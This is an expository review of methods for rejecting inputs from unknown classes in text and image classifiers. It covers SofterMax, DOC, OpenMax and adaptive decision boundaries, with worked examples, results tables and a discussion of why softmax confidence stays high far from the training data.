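Training a classifier pushes the probability of the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0. Lin and Xu argue that the resulting network misclassifies unknown inputs with high confidence, and that such extreme probabilities are a poor basis for class thresholds. A softmax temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Lin and Xu choose the temperature that best calibrates the classifier on known inputs. The earlier method ODIN chooses the one that best separates known from unknown inputs, which requires examples of unknown inputs.

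The temperature T is chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation examples from the known classes. For a single example this is −log p, where p is the softened probability of the correct class. It is small when the classifier gives the correct class a high probability and large when the classifier is confidently wrong.

Suppose four validation pictures each produce logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for a third class, and three of them show cats while the fourth shows a dog. At T = 1 the classifier's confidence in "cat" is 0.84, but it is right only 75% of the time. The average negative log-likelihood is 0.670 at T = 1, 0.656 at T = 1.2 and 0.714 at T = 2. The best temperature is close to 1.2, which lowers the confidence to 0.79.

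SofterMax then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the softened probabilities that examples of each class get for their own class. The threshold for the class is

t = max(0.5, μ − 2σ)

Unlike DOC, this formula uses the actual mean instead of 1, needs no mirror points, and subtracts two standard deviations instead of three. For the probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the mean is 0.955 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so the threshold is 0.885, while DOC's is 0.83.

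SofterMax scores a new input by its largest margin, p_i − t_i, over all classes i, and rejects the input if the score is negative. Say the thresholds are 0.88 for cat and 0.60 for dog. An input with probabilities of 0.84 for cat and 0.11 for dog has margins of −0.04 and −0.49, so SofterMax rejects it. An input with 0.25 for cat and 0.70 for dog has a margin of 0.10 for dog, so SofterMax accepts it even though its highest probability is lower. Because softmax probabilities sum to one and no threshold is below 0.5, an input can't exceed the thresholds of two classes at once, and SofterMax can't assign a label whose probability is below its threshold, as DOC can.

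SofterMax computes the thresholds after softening, so raising the temperature lowers them along with the probabilities, rather than simply pushing more inputs below a fixed threshold.

### Tests on three dialogue datasets

Lin and Xu tested SofterMax on three collections of dialogue. SNIPS contains requests to a voice assistant, with seven intents of roughly equal size. ATIS contains questions about air travel, with 18 intents, the most common quarter of which account for about 94% of the training data. SwDA contains 1,155 two-person telephone conversations, with utterances of 42 types. Their classifiers were 97% accurate on SNIPS, 99% on ATIS and 77% on SwDA when every class was known.

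The experiments used a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes as known, removed the others from the training and validation data, and averaged the results of ten runs. Common classes were more likely to be chosen as known. All the methods used the same kind of classifier for a given dataset. The baselines included a softmax threshold of 0.5 for all classes, DOC, and "DOC with softmax", which kept DOC's class thresholds but replaced the sigmoids with softmax. The table shows F1 in percent for the unknown class alone.

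| Test | Softmax at 0.5 | DOC | DOC with softmax | SofterMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% known | – | 72.5 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| SNIPS, 50% known | 6.15 | 67.9 | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| SNIPS, 75% known | 8.32 | 63.9 | 61.8 | 67.2 |
| ATIS, 25% known | 8.14 | 61.6 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
| ATIS, 50% known | 15.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| ATIS, 75% known | 17.2 | 37.7 | 39.7 | 40.7 |
| SwDA, 25% known | 19.3 | 25.4 | 23.6 | 28.0 |
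| SwDA, 50% known | 18.4 | 19.6 | 18.9 | 20.7 |
| SwDA, 75% known | 8.36 | 7.63 | 7.67 | 7.51 |

SofterMax had the highest score in eight of the nine settings. The exception was SwDA with 75% of classes known, where SofterMax scored lowest and the plain threshold scored highest, although all four methods performed poorly and were within a point of each other. Lin and Xu attribute the poor results on SwDA to noisy labels, since human labellers agree with each other only 84% of the time. A classifier that is wrong on nearly a quarter of known inputs will also be unsure about many of them, so low confidence is a weak sign of an unknown class.

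The SNIPS entry is blank because the plain threshold cannot reject anything there. When only a quarter of the seven classes are known, the model has at most two classes to choose from, and the higher of two softmax probabilities is never below 0.5.

The F1 scores for the unknown class need careful interpretation because they depend on the share of test inputs that are unknown. If two of seven equally common classes are known, a method that rejects every input gets an F1 of 83% for the unknown class, more than SofterMax's 78.8%. With five classes known, rejecting every input gets 44%, far below SofterMax's 67.2%. Lin and Xu also measured F1 across all classes, which penalises indiscriminate rejection, and found that SofterMax improved it on SNIPS and ATIS and did not lower it on SwDA.

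The same arithmetic may partly explain another of their observations, that almost every method did worse as the number of known classes grew. They attribute this to unknown classes overlapping more in meaning with the known ones, but F1 can also fall without any change in a method's ability to tell known from unknown. If a method always rejects 70% of unknown inputs and 10% of known ones, its F1 for the unknown class on SNIPS would fall from 80% with two known classes to 72% with five.

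### Strict thresholds and separate thresholds

SofterMax's gain over softmax with a plain 0.5 threshold comes from two changes. DOC with softmax changes only the thresholds, and SofterMax then adds the softening.

| Test | Points gained from class thresholds | Points gained from softening |
|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% known | – | 6.0 |
| SNIPS, 50% known | 59.6 | 4.8 |
| SNIPS, 75% known | 53.5 | 5.4 |
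| ATIS, 25% known | 55.5 | 3.6 |
| ATIS, 50% known | 48.0 | 2.2 |
| ATIS, 75% known | 22.5 | 1.0 |
| SwDA, 25% known | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| SwDA, 50% known | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| SwDA, 75% known | −0.7 | −0.2 |

On SNIPS and ATIS, the thresholds accounted for nearly all of the improvement, because the classifiers were so confident that hardly any input fell below 0.5. DOC and DOC with softmax scored within about two points of each other throughout, and Lin and Xu conclude that DOC's success comes more from its thresholds than from its sigmoids.

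The class thresholds are stricter than the plain threshold, and each class has its own. Neither Shu and colleagues nor Lin and Xu compared them with a single strict threshold, such as 0.9 for every class, so we can't tell from their results which difference matters.

Two studies of images suggest that the strictness of thresholds matters more than whether each class has its own. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, trained an ordinary softmax network on 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet and used the other 500 as unknowns. A single threshold for all classes gave an AUROC of 0.785, and DOC's separate class thresholds gave 0.786. On Places, a collection of scenes, both gave 0.589. AUROC measures how well known inputs rank above unknown ones across all levels of strictness, so separate thresholds hardly improved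 that ranking.

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared thresholds of equal strictness on seven image classifiers. They set the thresholds to accept 95% of known inputs, either overall or within each class. With softmax confidence as the score, the average share of unknown inputs accepted differed by at most two percentage points between the two methods for five of the classifiers. Class-wise thresholds reduced that share from 50% to 40% for a traffic-sign classifier and raised it from 64% to 70% for one trained on ImageNet.

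Separate thresholds did make acceptance rates more even across known classes. With the largest logit as the score, a common threshold accepted only 73% of the inputs from one ImageNet class and all the inputs from another. Separate thresholds narrowed the range to 90–95%. They also keep the rate of wrongly rejected inputs steady when some classes become more common, which is a good reason to use them even if they catch no more unknown inputs.

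Guarrera and colleagues warn that a class with very few examples is not a sound basis for setting a threshold. In ATIS, if three quarters of the 18 classes share 6% of the training data, those classes have about two dozen examples each on average. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) offers a simpler way to set class thresholds from known examples alone. It places each threshold at a chosen quantile of the class's scores, such as the value that 95% of them exceed. This avoids assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, but a quantile estimated from two dozen examples is still imprecise.

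DOC has mostly kept its advantage over plain softmax with BERT, a stronger language network. In *Deep Open Intent Classification with Adaptive Decision Boundary*, Zhang, Xu and Lin (2020) compared DOC with softmax at a threshold of 0.5 on banking queries, on requests covering 150 intents, and on titles of technical questions from Stack Overflow. DOC had the higher macro-F1 in six of nine settings. On Stack Overflow titles with 75% of classes known, its F1 for the unknown class was 16.8, against 34.0 for plain softmax. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the same three datasets in *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification*, and DOC had the higher macro-F1 in all nine settings. On Stack Overflow titles with 75% of classes known, its macro-F1 was 78.1, against 76.2 for softmax. Both comparisons change the output layer along with the thresholds,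 so they support DOC as a whole and not the thresholds alone.

### Does calibration explain the gain from softening?

Lin and Xu attribute the remaining gain to calibration. They argue that calibrated confidence is more reasonable and so leads to more reasonable thresholds, which reject unknown inputs better. Their own measurements fit this explanation poorly. The table shows the fitted temperatures and the expected calibration error (ECE) on known validation data.

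| Test | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% known | 1.44 | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| SNIPS, 50% known | 1.48 | 0.11% | 0.16% |
| SNIPS, 75% known | 1.28 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| ATIS, 25% known | 1.49 | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| ATIS, 50% known | 1.34 | 0.52% | 0.67% |
| ATIS, 75% known | 1.36 | 0.77% | 0.85% |
| SwDA, 25% known | 1.34 | 5.26% | 2.63% |
| SwDA, 50% known | 1.27 | 5.98% | 2.58% |
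| SwDA, 75% known | 1.33 | 7.45% | 2.86% |

On SNIPS and ATIS, the classifiers were already almost perfectly calibrated. Softening slightly increased calibration error in five of six settings and left it unchanged in the other, yet F1 for the unknown class rose in all six. Calibration improved most on SwDA with 75% of classes known, the only setting in which softening did not help rejection.

The fitting procedure chose a temperature of 1.44, which is high for a classifier with an ECE of 0.01%. The procedure minimises negative log-likelihood, not ECE, and negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong prediction that gives the correct class a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, about as much as 6,900 correct predictions made with probability 0.999. A handful of such mistakes can therefore raise the temperature even when average confidence matches accuracy.

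Lin and Xu could reply that calibration on known inputs is irrelevant. They acknowledge that their ECE covers only known classes, so softening may have corrected overconfidence on unknown inputs that ECE did not measure. But the explanation would then rest on softer probabilities, and calibration would only be a convenient way to pick a temperature.

Results at a much higher temperature also count against calibration as the cause. Yilmaz and Toraman (2022), in *D2U*, fixed T at 1,000 for BERT classifiers on six datasets of user requests. AUROC rose by about one point on five of the datasets, including SNIPS, and fell by one point on the sixth. Calibration did not produce those gains, because at that temperature the confidence on SNIPS would be about one seventh for every input, which is far too low for an accurate classifier.

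Softening may not account for all of the gain in Lin and Xu's tests. To set its thresholds, SofterMax subtracts two standard deviations from the actual mean, while DOC's own formula subtracts three from 1. If DOC with softmax kept that formula, then SofterMax changed both the temperature and the strictness of the thresholds, and the example with four probabilities shows that SofterMax's formula can be stricter. Rejecting more inputs can raise F1 for the unknown class when unknown inputs are plentiful, as they are with 25% of the classes known. A cleaner test would adjust the thresholds so that both methods accept the same share of known inputs, then vary only the temperature.

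### Adding the local outlier factor

Lin and Xu's full method, SMDN (SofterMax and deep novelty detection), combines SofterMax output probabilities with the local outlier factor (LOF), an older technique that flags points in unusually sparse surroundings. They apply LOF to the network's features from the layer just before the logits.

LOF compares the density around a point A with the density around its k nearest neighbours. For each neighbour B, it takes the distance from A to B or the distance from B to B's k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. The density at A is 1 divided by the average of these distances. The LOF of A is the average density at its neighbours divided by the density at A. A value near 1 means A is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value means A is isolated.

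Suppose the training examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, with k = 2, and a new point arrives at 8. Its nearest neighbours are at 4 and 3, and the average distance is 4.5, so its density is 1/4.5. Each neighbour has a density of 1/1.5, so the LOF is 4.5/1.5, or 3. Now suppose the training examples are at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the new point is at 44. It is again 4 away from the nearest example, but its LOF is only 1.13, because gaps of that size are normal there. LOF adapts to how spread out the known data are in each region.

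Lin and Xu used 20 neighbours. Because SofterMax margins and LOF values are on different scales, Lin and Xu converted both with Platt scaling, which passes a score f through the function 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)), where A and B are fitted. This gives a "novelty probability" that equals 0.5 for inputs on a method's decision boundary. SMDN combines the two probabilities and rejects an input if the joint value is above 0.5. The table shows F1 for the unknown class in percent.

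| Test | SofterMax | LOF | SMDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS, 25% known | 78.8 | 76.0 | 79.8 |
| SNIPS, 50% known | 70.5 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| SNIPS, 75% known | 67.2 | 65.8 | 71.0 |
| ATIS, 25% known | 67.2 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| ATIS, 50% known | 65.5 | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| ATIS, 75% known | 40.7 | 38.9 | 41.7 |
| SwDA, 25% known | 28.0 | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| SwDA, 50% known | 20.7 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| SwDA, 75% known | 7.51 | 4.50 | 8.44 |

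Combining SofterMax with LOF beat either method alone in all six settings on SNIPS and ATIS. Lin and Xu observed that the two methods tend to make different mistakes, with SofterMax accepting some unknown inputs and LOF rejecting some known ones. On SwDA, where LOF did much worse than SofterMax, adding LOF to SofterMax lowered the score by 7.2 points with 25% of classes known and by 2.3 points with 50%.

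SMDN requires neither retraining nor unknown examples, so it still fits the claim that a trained classifier already holds the needed information. But its gains on SNIPS and ATIS suggest that some of this information is in the features and missing from the thresholded probabilities. Zou and colleagues found a much larger gap with a method that fits a boundary around each class in feature space, although they also trained the features for that purpose. On Stack Overflow titles with 25% of classes known, their method had a macro-F1 of 84.4, compared with 45.8 for DOC.

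## The case for bounding acceptance by distance from known data

The local outlier factor improved on SofterMax by using distances between features. Scheirer, Boult, Bendale and their colleagues go further and argue that distance from known data should determine whether a classifier accepts an input. Scheirer and colleagues wrote that an input should get a known label only if it lies within a limited distance of known data.

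Proponents of a distance bound reject confidence as a substitute because unknown inputs need not look uncertain to a classifier. As *Learning and the Unknown* puts it, "uncertain is not unknown". A classifier that was never trained on foxes might give a sharp photo of one a probability of 0.95 for "dog". Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, therefore describe a threshold on output probabilities as a way to reject uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. They report that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low probability for every class.

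### Why stricter thresholds leave the region open

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes each logit as w · h + b, where h is the input's feature vector, w holds the weights for the class and b is a constant. DOC accepts an input into a class if the sigmoid of this logit exceeds a threshold t, which happens exactly when

w · h + b > log(t / (1 − t))

This is a half-space, as with the linear SVM. The right-hand side is 0 for a threshold of 0.5, 2.2 for 0.9 and 6.9 for 0.999. A stricter threshold therefore moves the boundary further along w, but the region beyond it remains unbounded. Jang and Kim make the same point about networks with a single output layer, and warn that such a region is likely to include space that contains no examples of the class. They also prove that a sigmoid output falls with distance only in the direction opposite to w.

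Softmax compares logits with each other, but its accepted region is no more bounded. With two known classes and temperature T, the probability of the first class exceeds t exactly when

z₁ − z₂ > T · log(t / (1 − t))

which is again a half-space. With more classes, imagine moving in a straight line through feature space. Every logit changes at a constant rate, and unless there is a tie, one class gains on all the others. Its lead grows without limit, so its probability approaches 1 and eventually passes any threshold below 1.

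A higher temperature moves the acceptance boundary farther out but leaves the accepted region unbounded. Consider a classifier with one feature, x, and logits of x for cat and −x for dog. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts as a cat everything above 1.1 at T = 1, everything above 11 at T = 10 and everything above 1,100 at T = 1,000. SofterMax recomputes its thresholds after softening, which moves the boundary again, but the region still has no outer limit.

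Softmax can hide an input's distance from the known data even when the logits are based on distance. Suppose that cats are centred on 0 and dogs on 2, and that each class's logit is minus half the squared distance to its centre. An input at 2, exactly on the dogs' centre, has logits of −2 for cat and 0 for dog, so its probability of being a dog is 0.88. An input at 10 has logits of −50 and −32, which raise that probability above 0.9999. This input is far from both centres, but softmax uses only the difference between the logits, which has grown from 2 to 18. In their paper on open-world recognition, Bendale and Boult warn that this makes thresholds very hard to set for classifiers that compare distances to class means.

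### Confidence far from the training data

These half-spaces lie in feature space. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks does not map every strange input to a harmless place there. The theorem covers networks that combine ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

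Such a network is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the input's values plus a constant. Let f_k(x) be the logit of class k. If no two classes have the same weights in any region, then for almost every input x there is a class k for which

exp(f_k(αx)) / [exp(f₁(αx)) + … + exp(f_K(αx))] → 1 as α → ∞

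Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves it away from the origin in a straight line. Along almost every such line, confidence in some class tends to 1.

The proof follows one of these lines. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves a region can never re-enter it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of each class l has the form s_l·α + a_l, with a fixed slope s_l. If class k has the steepest slope, its probability is

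1 / (1 + Σ exp((s_l − s_k)·α + a_l − a_k))

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every s_l − s_k is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the probability rises towards 1. Two classes can tie for the steepest slope, but only for a set of inputs with zero volume.

Suppose the logits in the last region are 0.5α for cat, 0.3α + 3 for dog and 0.1α + 1 for horse. Dog has the largest logit until α reaches 15. At α = 50 the logits are 25, 18 and 6, and confidence in "cat" is 0.999. A temperature of 10 lowers that to 0.61, but at the same temperature it is above 0.999 again by α = 500. Hein and colleagues remark that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option can detect these inputs. In their view, processing the softmax scores afterwards is not enough, and one has to change the network or its training, or add a separate model of the data.

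They contrast this with radial basis function (RBF) networks, which score an input by its closeness to each training example x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl · exp(−γ · ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the training examples, every exponential is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

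r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. With three classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.05, this holds for every input more than 2.1 from all the training examples. A softmax threshold of 0.5 then rejects all of them. Thresholds on confidence can therefore bound the accepted region, provided that the logits stop growing away from the data.

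Making a ReLU network Bayesian also partly fixes its overconfidence. A Bayesian network treats its weights as uncertain and averages its predictions over their possible values. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that, with two classes and a Gaussian distribution over the weights, confidence far from the data approaches a limit below 1. The spread of that distribution determines the limit, and a threshold helps only if it is above the limit. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that these networks can still be overconfident, though less so than ordinary ones.

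### Images have a limited range

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without bound. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no image can be arbitrarily far from the others, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not directly apply to images. The theorem also does not cover transformers such as BERT, because their attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear.

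The same construction nevertheless worked on image classifiers. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that gave 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for two classifiers of small photographs, and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. After they clipped the results back to the valid range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still had confidence above 95%. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the pixel values to the maximum, so images scaled by that factor were mostly white with scattered specks.

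The digit classifier had an average confidence of 46% on smoothed noise and 99% on real digits, so a threshold could easily separate the two. But when Hein and colleagues adjusted each noise pixel by up to 0.3 to maximise confidence, average confidence rose to 100% for all four classifiers, and AUROC fell to 0.035 or less. The adjusted noise received higher confidence than nearly all the real images, so raising the threshold would reject the real images first.

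Bendale and Boult base much of their argument on fooling images, which Nguyen and colleagues made with an evolutionary algorithm or by repeatedly adjusting pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. People cannot recognise the class in most of these images, but networks assign it with near certainty. The images are good evidence that networks can be highly confident about inputs that are not close to known data, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Nguyen and colleagues searched for them deliberately.

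### Scores that fall with distance

If confidence can rise without limit away from the data, one remedy is to use a score that cannot. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* introduced the condition called compact abating probability, under which the probability of belonging to a class falls as an input moves from known data towards open space. In Jang and Kim's statement of it, a score A(h) is abating if for every point h there is a training example h* of the class such that

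0 < A(h) ≤ Ψ(d(h, h*))

Here d is distance, and Ψ is a continuous, decreasing function whose square has a finite integral, so Ψ approaches zero as d grows.

Under this condition, a threshold limits how far an accepted input can be from the training data. Suppose Ψ(d) = exp(−d²). An input can score at least 0.5 only if it lies within 0.83 of some training example, and at least 0.9 only if it lies within 0.32 of one. The accepted region always fits inside a finite set of balls around the training examples, and a stricter threshold shrinks those balls. In their open-world paper, Bendale and Boult proved that a sum of such scores with nonnegative weights also has this property. They cautioned that the result does not cover every method with a reject option, and gave the thresholding of convolutional networks as an exception.

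The first method built on this condition was the Weibull-calibrated SVM, or W-SVM. As Geng and colleagues describe it, one SVM models only where the known data lie, and the method rejects any input whose score from that SVM is below a very low threshold, such as 0.001. A second SVM then compares the remaining inputs with the known classes, and the method either assigns each input to a class or rejects it.

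### How OpenMax works

OpenMax adds distance-based rejection to already trained deep networks. Bendale and Boult represent each input by its activation vector, the list of its logits for all the known classes. They expect these vectors to follow patterns. For example, a photo of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for baseballs. A fooling image may score very highly for "hammerhead" without raising the related scores, so its activation vector is far from those of real hammerheads.

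For each class, OpenMax computes the mean activation vector of the training examples that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each of those examples lies from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (the 20 largest in the main experiments). It uses a Weibull because, according to extreme value theory, the largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of a few standard distributions, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. The fitted curve gives F(d), the estimated probability that an input at distance d from the mean is an outlier for the class.

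When a new input arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and reduces the logits of the top m classes, with m = 10 in the experiments. The class at rank i keeps a share

ω_i = 1 − ((m − i) / m) · F_i(d_i)

of its logit v_i, so the top class can lose up to 90% of it. The paper's printed formula has 1 − F in place of F, which would penalise inputs close to the mean, but its text describes F. The amounts removed add up to a logit for a new class, "unknown":

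v₀ = Σ_i (1 − ω_i) · v_i

OpenMax applies softmax to the reduced logits together with v₀. It rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold. The second test lets OpenMax reject uncertain inputs as well as distant ones. Bendale and Boult keep it because some unknown inputs lie near a class mean but have low scores.

Suppose the mean activation vector for cats is 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 6 for horse. One input has these logits, and another has 4, 2 and 1. Softmax gives both a probability of 0.84 for cat, but the second input is 8.7 away from the cats' mean. Let m be 3, and suppose the outlier probability for the second input is 0.9 for both cat and dog. OpenMax reduces its logits to 1.6, 1.4 and 1 and gives "unknown" a logit of 3. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.63, so OpenMax rejects the input. For the first input, suppose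 the outlier probability is 0 for cat and 0.9 for dog. OpenMax then gives it a probability of 0.94 for cat. OpenMax can separate the two inputs because it uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards.

### The ImageNet test

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. They used 80,000 images: 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that ImageNet dropped after an earlier edition, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold (4.3% of the test) and 9,847 more than AlexNet with no rejection (12.3%).

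AlexNet labels about 57% of the known images correctly and cannot reject anything, so it was right on about 36% of all the test images. The gains therefore imply about 44% for thresholded softmax and 48% for OpenMax. Adding a threshold improved on plain AlexNet by about 8 percentage points, and using distance added about 4 more.

Half of the unknown images were fooling images, on which OpenMax did particularly well, so the overall gain does not show how much it helped with real unknown classes. Bendale and Boult also chose OpenMax's settings using some images from unknown classes, though no fooling images. For comparison, they trained a 1-vs-set machine on the same activation vectors. This machine, which accepts inputs within unbounded slabs, had an F-measure of 0.407, compared with 0.595 for OpenMax.

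When the Weibull fit used more than 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images, but it also rejected so many known ones that the F-measure fell. Geng and colleagues note that extreme value theory offers no principled way to choose the number of distances.

OpenMax summarises each class by a single mean, which suits a class whose examples form one compact group. Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015), in *The Extreme Value Machine*, instead place a separate score around individual training examples. An example x_i supports a new input x' with strength

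exp(−(‖x_i − x'‖ / λ_i)^κ_i)

where λ_i and κ_i come from a Weibull fit to half the distances between x_i and the nearest examples of other classes. With λ = 2 and κ = 3, the strength is 0.88 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at 2 and 0.03 at 3. The method picks the class of the example with the strongest support and rejects the input if that support is below a threshold.

These regions can follow a class of any shape, but their size depends on the other known classes, and they are large when those classes are far away. Fei and Liu's balls had the same weakness. Geng and colleagues list this reliance on the layout of known classes as a risk when unknown classes are arranged differently.

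### Learning a sphere for each class

The adaptive decision boundary method (ADB) sets the size of each class's acceptance region from that class's own examples. Zhang and colleagues first train BERT to classify the known intents with softmax. They then freeze the network, centre a ball on each class's mean feature vector c_k, and learn the ball's radius Δ_k. ADB rejects an input that falls outside every ball and otherwise picks the class with the nearest centre. It needs no examples of unknown classes.

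The loss for learning the radius has two parts. A training example outside its ball adds its distance from the surface and pulls the radius outwards. An example inside also adds its distance from the surface, but pulls the radius inwards. Zhang and colleagues describe the two pulls as a balance between empirical risk and open-space risk, although they never measure any volume. Together, the two parts equal

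average of | ‖z_i − c_k‖ − Δ_k |

over the class's training examples, where z_i is an example's feature vector.

This average is smallest when the radius equals the median distance. If five examples lie at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 from the centre, the best radius is 3, and the outlier at 10 has no more influence than if it were at 5. Minimising the loss exactly would therefore leave about half of the training examples outside their ball. The balls must have been larger than that in the tests, because rejecting half of the inputs from a class limits its F1 to 67%, and ADB's average F1 for known classes was between 71% and 89%.

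The table shows macro-F1 in percent for three methods that use the same BERT network. OpenMax ran with its default settings because there were no unknown examples to tune it on.

| Test | DOC | OpenMax | ADB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 25% known | 58.0 | 54.1 | 71.6 |
| Banking, 50% known | 73.1 | 74.2 | 80.9 |
| Banking, 75% known | 83.3 | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| 150 intents, 25% known | 66.4 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
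| 150 intents, 50% known | 78.3 | 80.6 | 85.1 |
| 150 intents, 75% known | 83.6 | 73.2 | 88.5 |
| Stack Overflow, 25% known | 47.7 | 46.0 | 80.8 |
| Stack Overflow, 50% known | 62.8 | 68.2 | 85.8 |
| Stack Overflow, 75% known | 75.1 | 79.8 | 86.0 |

ADB had the highest score in every setting. Its lead over the better of the other two methods ranged from 1.9 points on banking queries with 75% of classes known to 33.1 points on Stack Overflow titles with 25% known. In the latter setting, ADB had a higher F1 than DOC for both the unknown class (90.9 compared with 41.3) and known classes (78.8 compared with 49.0).

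DOC's results cast some doubt on the view that acceptance must be bounded. Its thresholds leave every class's acceptance region unbounded, yet Shu and colleagues found that it beat OpenMax in every setting on newsgroups and Amazon reviews. With BERT, the results were more evenly split. OpenMax led in five of the nine settings, including all three with half the classes known, while DOC led in all three with a quarter known. The results for text therefore don't show whether OpenMax's use of distance is better or worse than a strict threshold on sigmoid outputs.

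The size of a bounded region matters too. Zhang and colleagues enlarged and shrank ADB's balls at test time, and both changes lowered accuracy. ADB's advantage over OpenMax probably comes more from how closely its regions fit the known data than from their being bounded.

### What the OpenMax guarantee covers

Bendale and Boult proved that OpenMax limits open-space risk, but only as measured in the space of activation vectors. They prefer to measure it there because pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows. Their earlier theorem extends such limits to the original space if the transformation is linear, but a deep network is not linear. A ReLU, for example, maps every negative number to zero, so a small interval around zero in its output corresponds to an infinite range of inputs. Similarly, a bounded region of activation vectors can contain the vectors of inputs that are nothing like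 the training images.

An adversary can exploit this with a fooling image, but the image has to imitate the whole pattern of 1,000 logits to pass OpenMax, which is harder than raising a single one. Geng and colleagues cite work by Rozsa and colleagues, who found that OpenMax resists traditional attacks better than softmax but is just as vulnerable to attacks that directly target the network's internal representations.

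The published formulas also fail to bound the accepted region in every direction within activation space, because they assume that the leading logits are positive. Suppose the logits are −4, −6 and −7, again with m = 3, and the input is so far from every mean that all the outlier probabilities are 1. The formulas multiply the cat logit by a third, which raises it from −4 to −1.3, and give "unknown" a logit of −4.7. OpenMax then labels the input a cat with a probability of 0.90, and multiplying all three original logits by a larger number pushes that probability towards 1. This may seldom matter in practice, because the top logit for a real image is usually positive.

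Inputs that resemble a known class are a more ordinary difficulty. Bendale and Boult write that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that is only a fine-grained variant of a known one, such as another kind of shark. Some of its failures on ImageNet involved such variants, and others involved different objects that looked very similar to a known class. The same limit applies to images altered almost invisibly to mislead the network. OpenMax rejected a hammerhead image altered to pass as a scuba diver, but Bendale and Boult expect it to miss one altered to pass as a great white shark, because the two shark classes have similar activation vectors.

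If an unknown input's features lie among those of a known class, any radius that rejects it will also reject known inputs. How much this matters depends on the features and on how often unknown inputs lie that close in practice. Geng and colleagues point out that the loss used to train the network under OpenMax does not directly push a class's examples towards their mean, and that training does not use the distance OpenMax relies on.

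## The case for better training over better thresholds

OpenMax and SofterMax both start from an already trained network, so neither can separate foxes from dogs if that network gives them the same features. Some researchers would therefore improve the training instead, but they disagree about how. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, argue that training an ordinary classifier well may be enough. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, train the network on examples it should reject.

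### Accuracy and rejection rise together

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on their known classes also tended to be better at detecting unknown ones. They trained an ordinary softmax classifier and two versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns points representing what each class is not and scores an input by its distance from them. All three used the same small network on the standard open-set tests, which ranged from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs with 20 of its 200 classes known. Across methods and tests, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95.

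That figure pools tests of very different difficulty. Digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from other digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. A strong correlation could therefore appear even if accuracy made no difference within any single test.

A larger experiment avoids this problem by keeping the classes fixed. Vaze and colleagues took networks of several designs, all trained to recognise the same 1,000 ImageNet classes, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes. The "hard" set was close to the known classes in ImageNet's tree of categories, and the "easy" set was far from them. The correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Within one family of networks, the ResNets, it was 0.99 and 1.00. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pre-training had included some of the unknown classes.

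Vaze and colleagues also improved one classifier step by step on TinyImageNet, scoring each input by its largest logit. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to training | Accuracy on known classes (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 100 passes through the data | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 passes and a smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Stronger random distortions of the images | 79.8 | 76.6 |
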